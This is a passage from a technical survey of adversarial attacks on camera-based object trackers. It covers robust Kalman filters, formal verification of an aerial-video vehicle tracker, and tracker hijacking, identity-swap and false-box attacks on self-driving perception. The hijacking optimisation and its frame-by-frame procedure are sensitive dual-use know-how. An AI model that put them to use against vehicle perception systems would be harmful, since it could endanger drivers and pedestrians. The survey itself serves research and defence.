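One simulation applied the attack to an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a motor keeps it upright. One network, trained on 500 pictures, estimated the rod's angle, and another controlled the motor using the images and the measured angular speed. The attack began with a difference of 0.001 in angle and in angular speed. It drove the rod into the unsafe region while the innovations of an extended Kalman filter, which handles nonlinear systems, stayed at their normal level. A less accurate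 estimate of the rod's true state made the attack easier to detect.

This theory assumes a much stronger attacker than most of the literature on adversarial perturbations does. It places no limit on how much an image may change, and it shows that suitable false images exist without showing how to compute them. Khazraei and colleagues expect such an attacker to work from inside the camera's firmware, its driver software or its connection to the controller. The results therefore describe the harm possible when an attacker controls the images completely. A sticker or an imperceptible change may not produce the necessary sequence of detections. The conditions for vulnerability are sufficient but not necessary, so a machine that does not meet them may still be vulnerable.

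### A Kalman filter designed for hostile measurements

The ordinary Kalman filter minimises the average squared error under random noise. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Tradeoffs in Robust State Estimation*, asked what the best linear filter would be if, on top of the noise, an adversary could add the worst possible disturbance of limited size. Let $Z$ be all the measurements from a stretch of time in one long vector, and let the matrix $L$ turn them into an estimate $LZ$ of the true state $\mathbf s^{*}$. The adversarially robust filter is the solution of

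$$\min_L\ \mathbb E\Big[\max_{\lVert\boldsymbol\delta\rVert\le\beta}\ \lVert \mathbf s^{*}-L(Z+\boldsymbol\delta)\rVert^2\Big]$$

The budget $\beta$ limits the combined size of the disturbance over all frames, so the adversary can spread the disturbance out or concentrate it in one measurement. Because the maximum is inside the average, the adversary chooses $\boldsymbol\delta$ after seeing the true state and the noise, and a real attacker would rarely know both.

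To find the worst disturbance, Zhang and colleagues start from the error that the filter would have made anyway, $\mathbf e = LZ - \mathbf s^{*}$. They split $L$ into independent channels by singular value decomposition. Channel $i$ takes in a pattern of measurements $\mathbf v_i$, multiplies it by a gain $g_i$ and produces a change in the estimate in direction $\mathbf u_i$. Apart from a special case, the worst disturbance is

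$$\boldsymbol\delta=\sum_i\frac{g_i\,(\mathbf u_i^T\mathbf e)}{\lambda-g_i^2}\,\mathbf v_i$$

where the number $\lambda$ is larger than every $g_i^2$ and has the value that uses up the budget exactly. The adversary pushes in the direction of the existing error and puts most of the effort into the channels with the highest gain. In the special case, the existing error is too small in the relevant directions to use up the budget this way, and the adversary spends the rest on the channel with the highest gain.

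Only $\lambda$, a single number, requires a numerical search, so finding the exact worst case takes little computation, which is rarely possible for a neural network. Zhang and colleagues could therefore generate random trajectories, compute the worst disturbance for each and adjust $L$ step by step. Because the problem is convex in $L$, the procedure converges to the best filter.

They also bound how much the adversary can add to the average squared error of any given linear filter. If the filter has more measurements than state variables, the added error lies between

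$$2\beta\,\mathbb E\lVert L^T\mathbf e\rVert\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2\beta\,\mathbb E\lVert L^T\mathbf e\rVert+\beta^2g_{\max}^2$$

where $g_{\max}$ is the largest channel gain. For a small budget the two bounds nearly coincide. Both show that a filter with high gains is more vulnerable, which agrees with the example above.

How high the gains have to be depends on observability, the degree to which the measurements reveal the state. The measure is the observability gramian,

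$$W=\sum_{t=0}^{N}(F^t)^TH^THF^t$$

A change $\mathbf x$ in the initial state changes the noise-free measurements by a combined size of $\sqrt{\mathbf x^TW\mathbf x}$. If $W$ has a small eigenvalue, a large change in the state along the corresponding eigenvector barely changes the measurements. To estimate that part of the state, the filter must amplify small differences in the measurements, and it amplifies a disturbance in the same way.

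In a tracker, the part that is hard to observe is usually speed. For six position measurements at intervals of $\Delta t$, the gramian of the constant-velocity model is

$$W=\begin{bmatrix}6&15\,\Delta t\\15\,\Delta t&55\,\Delta t^2\end{bmatrix}$$

Its smallest eigenvalue is 1.77 when $\Delta t = 1$ and 0.16 when $\Delta t = 0.1$, since an object barely moves during six closely spaced frames. With a budget of 0.5, an adversary can imitate a change in the state of size 0.38 at the longer interval and 1.23 at the shorter one, and most of the larger change is in speed. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations on this model, estimating the state at the start of the six measurements. When the interval was short, their robust estimator had a much smaller error under attack than the ordinary one, but this advantage shrank as the interval grew.

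The general theorems are consistent with this. The lower bound on the damage to an ordinary Kalman filter rises as the gramian gets smaller overall, and the upper bound falls as the gramian's smallest eigenvalue rises. The simplest versions of the theorems assume the dynamics only rotate and uniformly shrink the state. This excludes the constant-velocity model, but Zhang and colleagues report the same trends for general linear dynamics.

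The Kalman filter has the smallest possible average squared error under Gaussian noise, so a filter designed to resist attacks is less accurate when there is no attack. The robust filter gives less weight to the measurements, much as an ordinary filter does with a larger $R$. In simulations of systems with progressively poorer observability, error rose both with and without an attack, and protecting against the adversary caused a greater loss of ordinary accuracy. Replacing the linear estimator with a small neural network gave roughly the same trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness. The network's result may be too favourable, because the search for its worst disturbance was only approximate.

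Zhang and colleagues also tested the robust filter against a sine-wave sensor error with a period of ten steps. It did substantially better than the ordinary Kalman filter, which was still the best of the four they compared when the sine wave was absent. They call this error sensor drift, but it averages to zero over each period, and old errors die out by themselves in the simulated system. The steady drift described earlier is harder to handle because it looks exactly like real motion. A filter can respond less to it only by also responding less to real changes of speed.

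A follow-up paper, *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), moves from a fixed number of measurements to systems that run indefinitely. The adversary has limited average power and cannot use future noise to choose the present disturbance. The trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy again depends on observability. When the estimate is also used to control the machine, poor observability and poor controllability (the machine responds weakly to its controls) together make the trade-off worse.

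In the tracking problem that both papers address, the disturbance enters the measurements directly, without passing through an image or a neural network. In a camera-based tracker, the budget $\beta$ would limit how far the boxes move, and it has no fixed relation to the cap $\epsilon$ on changes to pixel values. An imperceptible change to an image may shift a box by half its width or remove it. To apply these guarantees, an engineer would first have to prove that no permitted change to the image can move the detections by more than $\beta$. The theory also assumes that every measurement arrives and is matched to the right object, so it does not cover missing detections, gates or mismatched tracks.

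## Formal verification of a vehicle tracker that works from aerial video

*Formal Verification of Robustness and Resilience of Learning-Enabled State Estimation Systems*, by Wei Huang, Yifan Zhou and colleagues, examines every pattern of matched, missed and mismatched detections for a tracker that follows one vehicle in aerial video. The method lists every track that an attacker could cause by hiding vehicles from a neural network, calculates how much image change each track requires, and identifies the failure that requires the least change.

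*Reliability Validation of Learning Enabled Vehicle Tracking* (2020), by Sun, Zhou and colleagues, began the project with a simpler definition: the tracker was reliable on a given image sequence if no adversary could move its track by more than a set threshold. According to Huang and colleagues, that study found that the system partly compensated for attacks on its network and could recover from some deviations. A second 2020 paper from the same group proposed a formal method for checking robustness. The full study treats compensation and recovery as separate properties and also tests a redesigned tracker.

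### The video and the detector

The video comes from the WPAFB 2009 dataset, named after Wright-Patterson Air Force Base. A camera system with six optical sensors recorded an area of about 35 square kilometres at 1.25 frames per second. The recording lasts about 13 minutes and has 1,025 frames, 512 for training and 513 for testing. Annotators marked every vehicle and its path by hand.

Each frame is 12,000 by 10,000 pixels, and a vehicle takes up less than 10 by 10. If the frame covers the full 35 square kilometres, a pixel is about half a metre wide. At that scale, a car at 50 km/h moves about 20 pixels between frames, more than twice its length. *HM-Net* (2021), which presents another detector and tracker for this kind of video, reports that almost no moving object overlaps its position in the previous frame. SORT's overlap test would therefore reject nearly every correct match, so a tracker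 for this video has to match by distance.

Vehicles this small have few recognisable features, so the detector looks for motion. It aligns earlier frames with the current one to cancel the camera's movement, then combines the last four or five into a background image. Pixels that differ enough from the background form blobs, each of which may be a vehicle. The threshold for this difference has to be low to catch faint vehicles, so the detector produces a huge number of blobs. Many come from poor alignment, changing light, or tall buildings and trees that appear to shift as the camera moves.

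A classification network then labels each blob as a vehicle (1) or anything else (0). Its input is a 21-by-21-pixel window from the current frame and the same window from the previous three frames, because a moving vehicle leaves a pattern over time that a badly aligned rooftop does not.

Blobs larger than 20 by 20 pixels may contain several vehicles, and blobs close together may belong to the same vehicle. In both cases, a regression network takes a 45-by-45 window from the same four frames and produces a 15-by-15 map in which bright peaks mark vehicles.

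### One filter and the nearest vehicle

The tracker uses a single Kalman filter with a constant-velocity model and the same settings as the worked example on filter theory. An operator supplies the starting point, and the filter assumes an initial speed of zero, with standard deviations of 30 pixels for position and 20 pixels per frame for speed. The first gate therefore reaches about 73 pixels along each axis, so the starting point only has to be near a vehicle.

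In each frame, the tracker takes the detection nearest to the prediction if it lies inside the gate. The tracker stops once missed detections push the uncertainty past a preset limit.

The tracker keeps a track only for the target. When the network misses the target, a neighbouring vehicle's detection has no track of its own to match, so the tracker can assign it to the target's track by mistake. The tracker has no appearance check that might reveal the error.

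### How hidden detections produce a tree

The attacker in this study can do one thing, which is to change the image around a vehicle until the classification network outputs 0 instead of 1. The cost of hiding detection $i$ is the size of that change,

$$\pi_i=\lVert\tilde x_i-x_i\rVert$$

where $x_i$ is the original image patch and $\tilde x_i$ the altered one. Huang and colleagues calculate the costs with two existing tools. DeepFool repeatedly moves the image toward the nearest decision boundary until the network's answer changes. DeepConcolic generates many test images by combining symbolic analysis of the network with ordinary runs, and the smallest successful change among them gives the cost.

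Suppose vehicles A, B and C are inside the gate, with A nearest to the prediction and C farthest away. Without an attack the tracker takes A. To make it take B, the attacker has to hide A, and to make it take C, the attacker has to hide both A and B. Hiding all three leaves the tracker with no detection. The cost of a branch is the sum of the costs of everything nearer than the detection the tracker ends up with:

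$$\varphi_k=\sum_{i:\,d_i<d_j}\pi_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the distance from detection $i$ to the prediction, and $j$ is the detection the tracker accepts. If the tracker accepts none, the sum covers every detection in the gate.

Each branch produces a different state estimate, and therefore a different prediction and gate for the next frame, where the attacker can choose again. These branches form a tree whose nodes are pairs $(\mathbf s_k, P_k)$, the state estimate and its covariance. Huang and colleagues call this a payoff and partially-ordered labelled transition system. "Payoff" is their word for the effort a transition takes, and the partial order records which detections the attacker must hide to reach another detection.

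The tree is finite, and so can be checked exhaustively, because a wrong measurement can only be the position of another detected vehicle. An attacker who could shift a box by any fraction of a pixel would have infinitely many options. However, this restriction leaves out attacks that place a false box wherever the attacker wants it.

In one scene, Huang and colleagues attacked the tracker at steps 5 and 6. At step 6, an attack with a cost of 10.47 hid the three nearest detections. Hiding a fourth raised the cost to 20.58 and made the tracker use the farthest detection, but the track deviated only slightly more because the gate limited the error.

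In another scene, a one-frame attack with a cost of 6.49 made the tracker accept a measurement from a vehicle in the opposite lane. This false measurement changed the speed estimate but did not reverse its direction, so the next prediction still moved forward, away from the oncoming vehicle. Three frames after the largest deviation, the track was back on its original path.

Huang and colleagues conclude that even an attacker with unlimited power can cause only deviations within a known bound, but this holds only for a single step. Over several steps, a wrong estimate moves the gate, and the total deviation can become far larger than any one gate.

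### Robustness and resilience as optimisation problems

Let $\mathbf s_k$ be the state estimate from unaltered images and $\tilde{\mathbf s}_k$ the estimate under attack. The attacker alters images from step $l$ to step $u$, and the track ends at step $e$. Robustness asks for the cheapest attack whose total deviation exceeds a limit:

$$\min_{\tilde\rho}\ \sum_{k=l+1}^{u}\varphi_k\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_{k=0}^{e}\lVert\mathbf s_k-\tilde{\mathbf s}_k\rVert>\epsilon_{\text{robustness}}$$

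where $\tilde\rho$ stands for any attacked track in the tree. A higher minimum means a more robust tracker, because the attacker has to change the images more.

Resilience concerns where the track ends. Among the tracks that are still wrong at the last step, the problem is to find the one with the smallest peak deviation:

$$\min_{\tilde\rho}\ \max_{l\le t\le u}\lVert\mathbf s_t-\tilde{\mathbf s}_t\rVert\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\lVert\mathbf s_e-\tilde{\mathbf s}_e\rVert>\epsilon_{\text{resilience}}$$

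This definition is meant to give the smallest disturbance from which the tracker fails to recover, regardless of the attacker's cost.

A track can have either property without the other. Huang and colleagues show one track that stays close to the original at every step but drifts slowly away and never returns, and another that moves far from the original and then recovers completely. The properties differ because a tracker runs over many steps and has time to recover. For a single neural network that turns one input into one output, the two definitions are the same.

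The deviation formula uses the whole state, so it combines position errors in pixels with speed errors in pixels per frame. An earlier version of the paper describes the same quantity as a distance between two locations. Combining them has little effect on the large deviations in the results, because a position difference of hundreds of pixels outweighs any plausible difference in speed.

### Why the search is hard

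Huang and colleagues prove that checking robustness is NP-complete. For such problems a computer can quickly check a proposed answer, but nobody knows a method that finds an answer quickly in every case. The proof uses a version of the knapsack problem, in which a buyer has to reach a minimum total capacity at the lowest price:

$$\min\sum_i v_ic_i\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_i g_ic_i>W,\quad c_i\in\{0,1\}$$

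In the knapsack problem, each item has a price $v_i$ and a capacity $g_i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if the buyer takes it. In the tracking version, an item is a step at which the attacker may act. The price is the size of the perturbation, the capacity is the deviation that perturbation adds, and $W$ is the robustness limit. Any method that solved every robustness problem quickly would also solve every knapsack problem quickly.

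The proof uses artificial transition systems in which the deviations can be any numbers, so it shows that the problem is hard in general. It does not show whether the problem is equally hard for the trees that a real Kalman filter produces.

For resilience, the paper cites other researchers' proof that constrained min-max problems are hard in general. This is a weaker argument, because a special case of a hard problem can be easy. Here, the "max" is just the largest of a few known numbers on each track. The earlier version of the paper claimed NP-completeness only for robustness.

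The algorithm lists every possible track. It runs the original track, goes back to the step before the attack and builds a tree of possible tracks one frame at a time. For each state, it finds the detections near the prediction, runs the Kalman filter once for each detection and records the cost. After the last attacked frame, it continues every track to the end on unaltered images. It then separates the tracks that break the limit from those that do not, and finds the lowest cost among those that break it.

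Storing each state saves time because tracks that begin the same way share the calculation. Huang and colleagues describe the running time as linear in the number of nodes, but that number grows exponentially with the length of the attack. With three branches at every step, four attacked frames give 81 tracks and twenty give about 3.5 billion. The experiments stay well below that number because their tracks have at most 20 steps and each attack spans only a few of them.

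### One scene with seventeen tracks

The main results come from one scene of 20 steps, about 16 seconds of video, with an attack at steps 6, 7 and 8. The tree had 17 tracks, counting the original. It would have had eight if the target had been the only vehicle inside every gate, because the attacker would then have had two options in each attacked frame.

Huang and colleagues set the robustness limit at a total deviation of 120 (an average of 6 per step) and the resilience limit at a final deviation of 1. Eight of the 16 attacked tracks exceeded the robustness limit, and six of those also failed to recover. The table lists half of the attacked tracks in order of cost.

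| Track | Perturbation cost | Total deviation | Largest deviation | Final deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.10 | 24.75 | 14.53 | 0.01 |
| 11 | 6.81 | 530.24 | 53.65 | 53.65 |
| 9 | 9.91 | 115.58 | 26.05 | 0.06 |
| 16 | 11.65 | 5,467.95 | 936.98 | 936.98 |
| 6 | 12.56 | 138.37 | 29.91 | 0.06 |
| 15 | 12.61 | 5,462.11 | 936.97 | 936.97 |
| 3 | 12.63 | 7.23 | 4.42 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 20.01 | 138.59 | 30.51 | 0.06 |

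Track 11 has the lowest attack cost of the tracks where robustness fails, at 6.81. Its total deviation is about ten times its final deviation, which is what would happen if the tracker had followed a neighbouring vehicle for ten frames while it drove alongside the target, about 54 pixels away. Tracks 15 and 16 end more than 900 pixels, or roughly 500 metres, from the original. Their total deviations are consistent with a steadily widening gap, as would happen if the tracker had switched to a vehicle driving away from the target.

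The size of a perturbation has little to do with the size of the error it causes. The perturbations for tracks 15 and 3 differ in size by only 0.02, yet the total deviation is 5,462 on one track and 7 on the other. The perturbation's size depends on how many vehicles the attacker has to hide and how firmly the network classifies each one, while the deviation depends on where the remaining vehicles are and which way they are driving.

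Adding a perturbation can reduce the tracker's total deviation. The cost of track 9 is exactly the sum of the costs of tracks 10 and 11, which suggests that track 9 combines their perturbations. Yet its total deviation is 115.58, against 530.24 for track 11 alone, and it recovers. The additional perturbation probably moved the prediction, so the later perturbation no longer led the tracker to the same wrong vehicle.

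A larger budget never leaves an attacker worse off, since the attacker can always choose an attack that uses less of it. With a budget below 3.10, the attacker can do nothing in this scene. The worst total deviation is 24.75 once the budget reaches 3.10, 530.24 once it reaches 6.81, and 5,467.95 once it reaches 11.65. The deviation rises in a few large jumps because each jump requires the attacker to be able to hide another particular set of vehicles.

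The choice of limits hardly affects these results. Any robustness limit from 24.75 to just under 530 gives the same minimum cost of 6.81. Every track that recovered ended within 0.07 of the original, and the rest ended at least 53.65 away, so any resilience limit between those values would give the same answer.

The resilience figure is 53.65, the smallest peak deviation among the tracks that did not recover. The largest peak among those that did is 30.51, on track 5. Huang and colleagues suggest that the system will recover if a defender can keep the deviation at or below 30.51. But the published peaks cover the whole track, while the definition covers only the attacked steps, and on track 11 the peak is also the final value. A track that will never recover may have a small deviation at first, so a value below 30.51 in one frame doesn't show that the tracker is safe. A defender would also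 need the unattacked track to measure the deviation.

### An uncertainty alarm and extra filters

The failures pointed to two changes in the design. One is an alarm based on the filter's uncertainty about position,

$$\tau_k=\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_k)$$

where $\Sigma_k$ is the position part of the covariance matrix and the trace adds up the variances along the two axes. During normal tracking $\tau$ falls and then levels off, so the alarm sounds whenever $\tau_k>\tau_{k-1}$. With the settings of this tracker, one missed frame roughly triples $\tau$, from about 33 to about 100 square pixels.

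The covariance does not depend on the value of the innovation, so the alarm in effect indicates only that the tracker had no detection to use. It cannot show that the tracker has accepted the wrong vehicle. It would also sound when a target disappears under a bridge or the network misses it by chance, and Huang and colleagues report no false alarm rate.

The other change gives the surrounding vehicles their own filters, which the paper calls joint Kalman filters. In each frame, the tracker calculates how likely every detection is under every track's prediction. It then goes through the pairs from most to least likely and assigns each detection to at most one track, a simpler method than the Hungarian algorithm.

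The tracker may start a new track from an unassigned detection near the target. It looks for another unassigned detection close by in the previous frame and uses the displacement between the two as the initial speed. It drops these extra tracks once their vehicles are far from the target.

If an attacker now hides the target, the detections around it are already assigned to other tracks. The target's filter has no detection to match, so it continues on prediction alone and matches the real vehicle again after the attack stops. In Huang and colleagues' example, the single filter switched to the nearest vehicle, while the redesigned tracker returned to its original path.

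The two changes work together because the extra filters turn a mismatch, which the alarm cannot detect, into a missing detection, which it can. When Huang and colleagues repeated the search on the 17-track scene with both in place, only the original track remained, and they report the minimum cost of breaking robustness as infinite. That result counts tracks that set off the alarm as eliminated, but the alarm only warns an operator or another part of the system and does not correct the estimate.

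The extra filters worked very well when the target drove straight during the attack and less well when it was on a curve. A constant-velocity prediction continues straight ahead, so the longer the detections are missing, the farther it moves from a turning vehicle. When the attack ends, another vehicle may be closer to the prediction than the target is. The tracker then depends on that vehicle already having its own track to avoid mistaking it for the target.

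The resilience figures stayed at 53.65 and 30.51. This looks odd beside the infinite cost, because no attacked tracks remain over which to take the minimum. Huang and colleagues explain that once a track has switched to the wrong vehicle, the filter no longer has any history of the right one. The unchanged figures therefore describe how far a track can stray before it is lost, if something does push it off course. The redesign does not help recover a lost track. To do that, the researchers propose adding information about what the vehicle looks like or where the roads run.

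### What the guarantee covers

Under the paper's definition, the tracker passes if the minimum cost is above a chosen threshold, which is supposed to guarantee that no attacker can succeed at a cost below that threshold. The guarantee depends on the list of possible tracks and on their costs. The list is complete within the model because the search covers every branch of the tree, but the costs are less certain.

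DeepFool finds a change large enough to fool the network, but a smaller change might also work, because the boundary between the network's two answers is curved and the method follows it only approximately. The true minimum for this scene may therefore be lower than 6.81, and better estimates could show that a different track requires the least change. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attack algorithm could change the results. A guarantee would require a proven lower bound on the change needed to hide each vehicle. Formal verification of the network itself can in principle supply such a bound, but the study does not use it to calculate the required changes.

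The paper does not give the scale of its pixel values, so it is also hard to tell how visible the changes would be. If a cost of 6.81 is an ordinary Euclidean distance and applies to a single patch of 21 by 21 pixels, spreading it evenly changes each pixel value by about 0.32. Nobody would notice this on a scale from 0 to 255, but on a scale from 0 to 1 it is about a third of the full range. The paper's definition also adds up the costs of the attacked steps, while its pseudocode divides that sum by $u-l$, which would halve the figures for an attack from step 6 to step 8.

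The classification network takes four frames at once, so part of a change made at step 6 can return in its input at step 7 as history. The change can also alter the background image. The model gives each frame its own cost and adds the costs up, so it doesn't account for one change making the next one easier or harder.

The model also limits what the attacker can do. It excludes errors in a vehicle's measured position, so it does not cover a steady drift. It also excludes attacks that turn a 0 into a 1, making the network accept a blob it would normally reject. The detector produces a huge number of these blobs, and accepting one would add a detection that the tree does not include. In the redesigned tracker, such a detection might not belong to any of the extra filters, so the target's own filter could accept it.

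The figures 6.81, 53.65 and infinity all come from one target in one recorded scene with three attacked steps. Huang and colleagues illustrate other attacks but don't summarize results across scenes, so readers cannot tell whether 6.81 is typical. The method needs the images in advance, because the tree and the costs depend on which vehicles are nearby and how the network classifies them. It can check a recording exhaustively, but a tracker in flight would need a new calculation for every new scene. Huang and colleagues leave a faster method for use during operation to future work.

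## Experiments on recorded and simulated video

The attacker in Huang and colleagues' verification can only hide vehicles, but in experiments on video it can also shift the detector's bounding boxes and add false ones. Researchers alter the images, run a real detector on them and pass its boxes to a tracker, so the experiments show which box errors a perturbation can produce. The video is made beforehand, so a wrong estimate never changes the later frames.

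### Why erasing a vehicle often fails

Many attacks on object detectors try to make an object disappear, but this usually has little effect on a tracker. The track's last estimated speed was correct, so the object is still close to its predicted position when the detector finds it again, and the tracker matches it to the same track.

The match fails only if the object has changed speed or direction in the meantime. For example, a tracker that requires an IoU of at least 0.3 can match a box 60 pixels wide with a sideways error of up to 32 pixels. If the object's speed in the image changes by 0.1 pixels per frame each frame, the prediction reaches that error after about 25 frames. If the speed changes ten times as fast, it reaches it after about eight.

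### Tracker hijacking

Jia and colleagues found that a shifted detection box does far more damage than a missing one. Their attack, called tracker hijacking, replaces the true box with a shifted one that still matches the existing track, which gives the track a false speed. When the attack stops, the track continues at that speed, and the object's real box no longer matches it.

With the gains from the worked example on filter theory (0.67 for position and 0.35 for speed), a 32-pixel shift moves the estimated position by 21.5 pixels and adds 11 pixels per frame to the estimated speed. One frame later, the prediction is nearly 33 pixels from the real box, just beyond what the overlap test allows. A Mahalanobis gate would widen after the miss and might accept the real box again, but the overlap requirement stays the same. The track therefore moves another 11 pixels away each frame until the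 tracker deletes it. With a deletion threshold of 60 frames, the gap grows to almost 700 pixels.

The real object has no track, so the planner receives a track for a nonexistent vehicle instead of the real one.

To place the false box, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\boldsymbol\delta}\ M(\mathbf z+\boldsymbol\delta,\ \hat{\mathbf z})\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad M\le M_{\max},\quad \mathrm{IoU}(\mathbf z+\boldsymbol\delta,\ \text{patch})\ge\gamma$$

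where $\mathbf z$ is the true box, $\hat{\mathbf z}$ the predicted one and $\boldsymbol\delta$ a shift in the direction the attacker wants. $M$ is the matching cost, which rises as the boxes overlap less, and $M_{\max}$ is the highest cost at which the tracker still accepts a match. The last condition makes the false box overlap the patch area by at least $\gamma$, because a patch most easily affects detections close to it.

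The algorithm then changes the pixels in the patch area until the detector outputs the false box instead of the real one. It updates the tracker with that result and checks whether the real box in the next frame still matches the track. If it does, the algorithm attacks that frame too. Only the first attacked frame needs a false box. After that, the attacker can erase the real box while the track keeps moving away at the false speed.

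### Twenty driving clips

Jia and colleagues drew 100 random clips from Berkeley Deep Drive, a collection of driving videos, and picked 20 by hand. In ten, the target was a parked vehicle, and the attack had to move its track into the road, which could make a self-driving car brake suddenly. In the other ten, the target was a moving vehicle, and the attack had to move its track off the road, which could cause the car behind to hit the vehicle. All clips ran at 30 frames per second.

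The detector was YOLOv3, a widely used real-time network. The tracker combined a constant-velocity Kalman filter with overlap matching and the Hungarian algorithm. Jia and colleagues varied the filter's measurement noise setting $R$ from 0.001 to 10 and reported that engineers usually choose a value between 0.01 and 10. They counted an attack as successful if the target's box no longer matched any existing track after the attack stopped.

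Hijacking a track took two to three consecutive attacked frames on average, whatever the thresholds for creating and deleting tracks. Attacks on three frames succeeded nearly 100% of the time, while attacks on a single frame succeeded 50% of the time at a noise setting of 0.1 and 30% at 0.01. Parked vehicles required fewer attacked frames than moving ones. Jia and colleagues explain that a parked vehicle already appears to move away from the approaching car, so a false speed toward the middle of the road differs more from its original speed.

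For comparison, they reproduced a 2018 patch attack that only erases the target. It succeeded at most 25% of the time unless it lasted as long as the deletion threshold. The paper's abstract compares this 25% with the hijacking attack's result at three frames, but the results section gives it as the highest rate for any erasing attack shorter than the threshold. The few successes among these shorter attacks came when the vehicle's heading changed while its bounding box was missing.

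In the one-frame results, the success rate was lower at $R = 0.01$ than at $R = 0.1$. This is puzzling because a lower $R$ raises the gains, so the same shift should produce a larger false speed and make hijacking easier. If both rates cover all 20 clips, the difference is four clips, which could easily be chance.

The figure of nearly 100% counts only frames in which the perturbation fooled the detector as intended. It measures how easily an attacker who already controls the bounding boxes can separate a track from its object, and excludes the difficulty of gaining that control.

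The success criterion does not distinguish a track that drifts slowly from one that moves quickly across the road, and Jia and colleagues do not report the size of the false speeds. The criterion also treats hijacking a track and erasing a vehicle as equal successes, although they have different consequences for a driver. With the thresholds Jia and colleagues recommend, a hijacked vehicle is missing from the output for 0.2 seconds, although its false track may last two seconds. An attacker who erases a vehicle long enough to delete its track can keep it out of the output for as long as the patch works.

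### Does erasure need to work 98% of the time?

Jia and colleagues say that an attack that only erases boxes must succeed in more than 98% of frames to affect the tracker, a rate no attack had reached. The figure comes from the deletion threshold: if the tracker deletes a track after 60 frames without a match, an attack that succeeds in 59 of every 60 frames (98.3%) can still fail, because one detection resets the count.

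The 98% figure applies to only one setting of the threshold. With a threshold of five frames, which they also tested, the same reasoning gives four out of five, or 80%. SORT allows only one missed frame and would lose the track after two.

The limit isn't sharp even for 60 frames, because the outcome depends on how long the attack takes to succeed in enough consecutive frames. Suppose each frame is an independent trial. An attack that works 98.3% of the time then needs about 105 frames on average, or 3.5 seconds of video, to produce 60 successes in a row. The best road test that Jia and colleagues cite had a success rate of 72%. At that rate, five successes in a row take about 15 frames on average, and 60 in a row take more than a year of video.

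In real video, an attack's results are correlated across frames. A patch tends to fail when it is too far away or at a bad angle, and to work repeatedly when conditions are good. An attack with a modest average success rate could therefore still succeed in 60 frames in a row at close range, where missing a vehicle matters most.

*Weighted Average Precision* (2020), a paper on recognising adversarial images, assumes that perturbations which don't fool the detector consistently have only a limited effect on a car with a Kalman filter. This is a fair assumption when the perturbations erase detections and the tracker waits many frames before deleting a track, but the one-frame hijacks show that it is unsafe when they shift the boxes.

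### A benchmark in simulated traffic

Jia and colleagues tested one tracker on a few selected targets. Wu and colleagues tested four trackers and scored them on every object in view, using video from CARLA, a driving simulator that supplies the true position of every vehicle. The four trackers were SORT; Deep SORT; Strong SORT, which refines Deep SORT; and OC-SORT, which revises SORT's motion estimates without adding an appearance network.

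The image-specific attack updated the perturbation with one optimisation step per frame for 300 consecutive frames on each of seven maps. The perturbation's strength was 8, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255, where a person would hardly notice the change. The attack fills images with small false boxes, but with only one step per frame, few boxes appeared at first and the trackers worked almost normally. More steps per frame would make the attack stronger, but the attacker would have to compute faster.

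Without an attack, HOTA with YOLOv3 was between 53.45% and 56.19%, depending on the tracker. Under the image-specific attack, it fell to between 14.85% and 17.03%. With the newer YOLOv4, it fell to between 25.06% and 26.86%. Under attack, scores differed by about two points between trackers and about ten between detectors. None of the trackers' methods of predicting and matching gave much protection once the detector's output was full of false boxes.

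The lowest MOTA was −772.60%, which means the errors added up to 8.7 times the number of true boxes. Missed boxes and identity switches together cannot exceed the number of true boxes, so there must have been at least 7.7 false boxes for every true one.

This number provides almost no information about position or speed errors. A tracker that followed every real car perfectly, with exact position and speed estimates, but also reported eight false boxes per car would have a MOTA of −700% and a HOTA of 33%. The attack may well have disturbed the real cars' tracks too, since a false box near a prediction can take the place of the true one, but the benchmark's three scores cannot separate that effect from the effect of the extra boxes. Wu and colleagues did not measure speed error.

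They also computed a universal perturbation from 100 iterations on images from a single map. It generally lowered the scores less than the image-specific attack did. They chose that map because its pattern worked best across all the maps, so the results are for the strongest of several candidates, and an attacker should not expect them from a first attempt.

Most of the false objects from this pattern were labeled as birds by YOLOv3 and as chairs by YOLOv4. Wu and colleagues point out that a driving system that tracks mainly vehicles would often discard such boxes before they reached the filter. An attacker could instead try to create false cars, but the benchmark did not include that attack.

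The detectors are old for a 2026 study. YOLOv3 dates from 2018 and YOLOv4 from 2020. Wu and colleagues also list YOLOX, from 2021, among the benchmark's detectors, but they report results only for the two older ones. Scores improved from YOLOv3 to YOLOv4, which suggests that the detector matters a great deal, so they are a poor guide to how a current detector would perform.

### Swapped identities and false boxes

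Other attacks target the labels that distinguish objects. *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* (2021) presents TraSw, which makes two neighbouring people exchange tracks. The perturbation changes how closely each person matches each track in appearance and position, until the tracker assigns each person to the other's track. Pedestrian trackers keep updating the description stored with each track because people turn and the light changes. After the swap, the tracker stores the wrong person's description and keeps following that person without further interference. In one example, a track that had followed person 19 ended up closer to person 24.

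TraSw had a higher success rate in the dense crowds of the MOT20 videos than in the more ordinary scenes of two other benchmarks. It also remained effective against ByteTrack, a stronger tracker on which the competing attacks did much worse. Hijacking worked poorly when adapted to pedestrian trackers, especially in crowds. Jia and colleagues had designed it for trackers that match objects by overlap alone, so an appearance check may explain part of the difference.

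After a swap, both boxes still surround real people, so the tracker reports correct positions under the wrong labels. The speed estimates stay wrong for longer if the two people move differently. When they walk in opposite directions, the filter must reverse its speed estimate, and for a few frames it predicts that each person will go where the other was heading.

The F&F attack, published in 2023, hides real objects (false negatives) and adds false boxes (false positives), so that the tracker loses the match between an object and its track and later gives the object a new label. Researchers have also published results for F&F and hijacking on a newer type of tracker that has no Kalman filter.

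### Trackers that learn what to remember

If an attacker can exploit a filter's fixed rules, replacing those rules with a trained network might help. In a query-based tracker, each followed object has a track query, a vector that encodes the object's appearance and motion. For each new image, a transformer network compares all the track queries with the image and outputs a box for each object. It also uses fresh queries to look for new objects. Another network then updates the track queries for the next frame. The tracker needs no separate matching step and has no gain, gate or constant-velocity rule.

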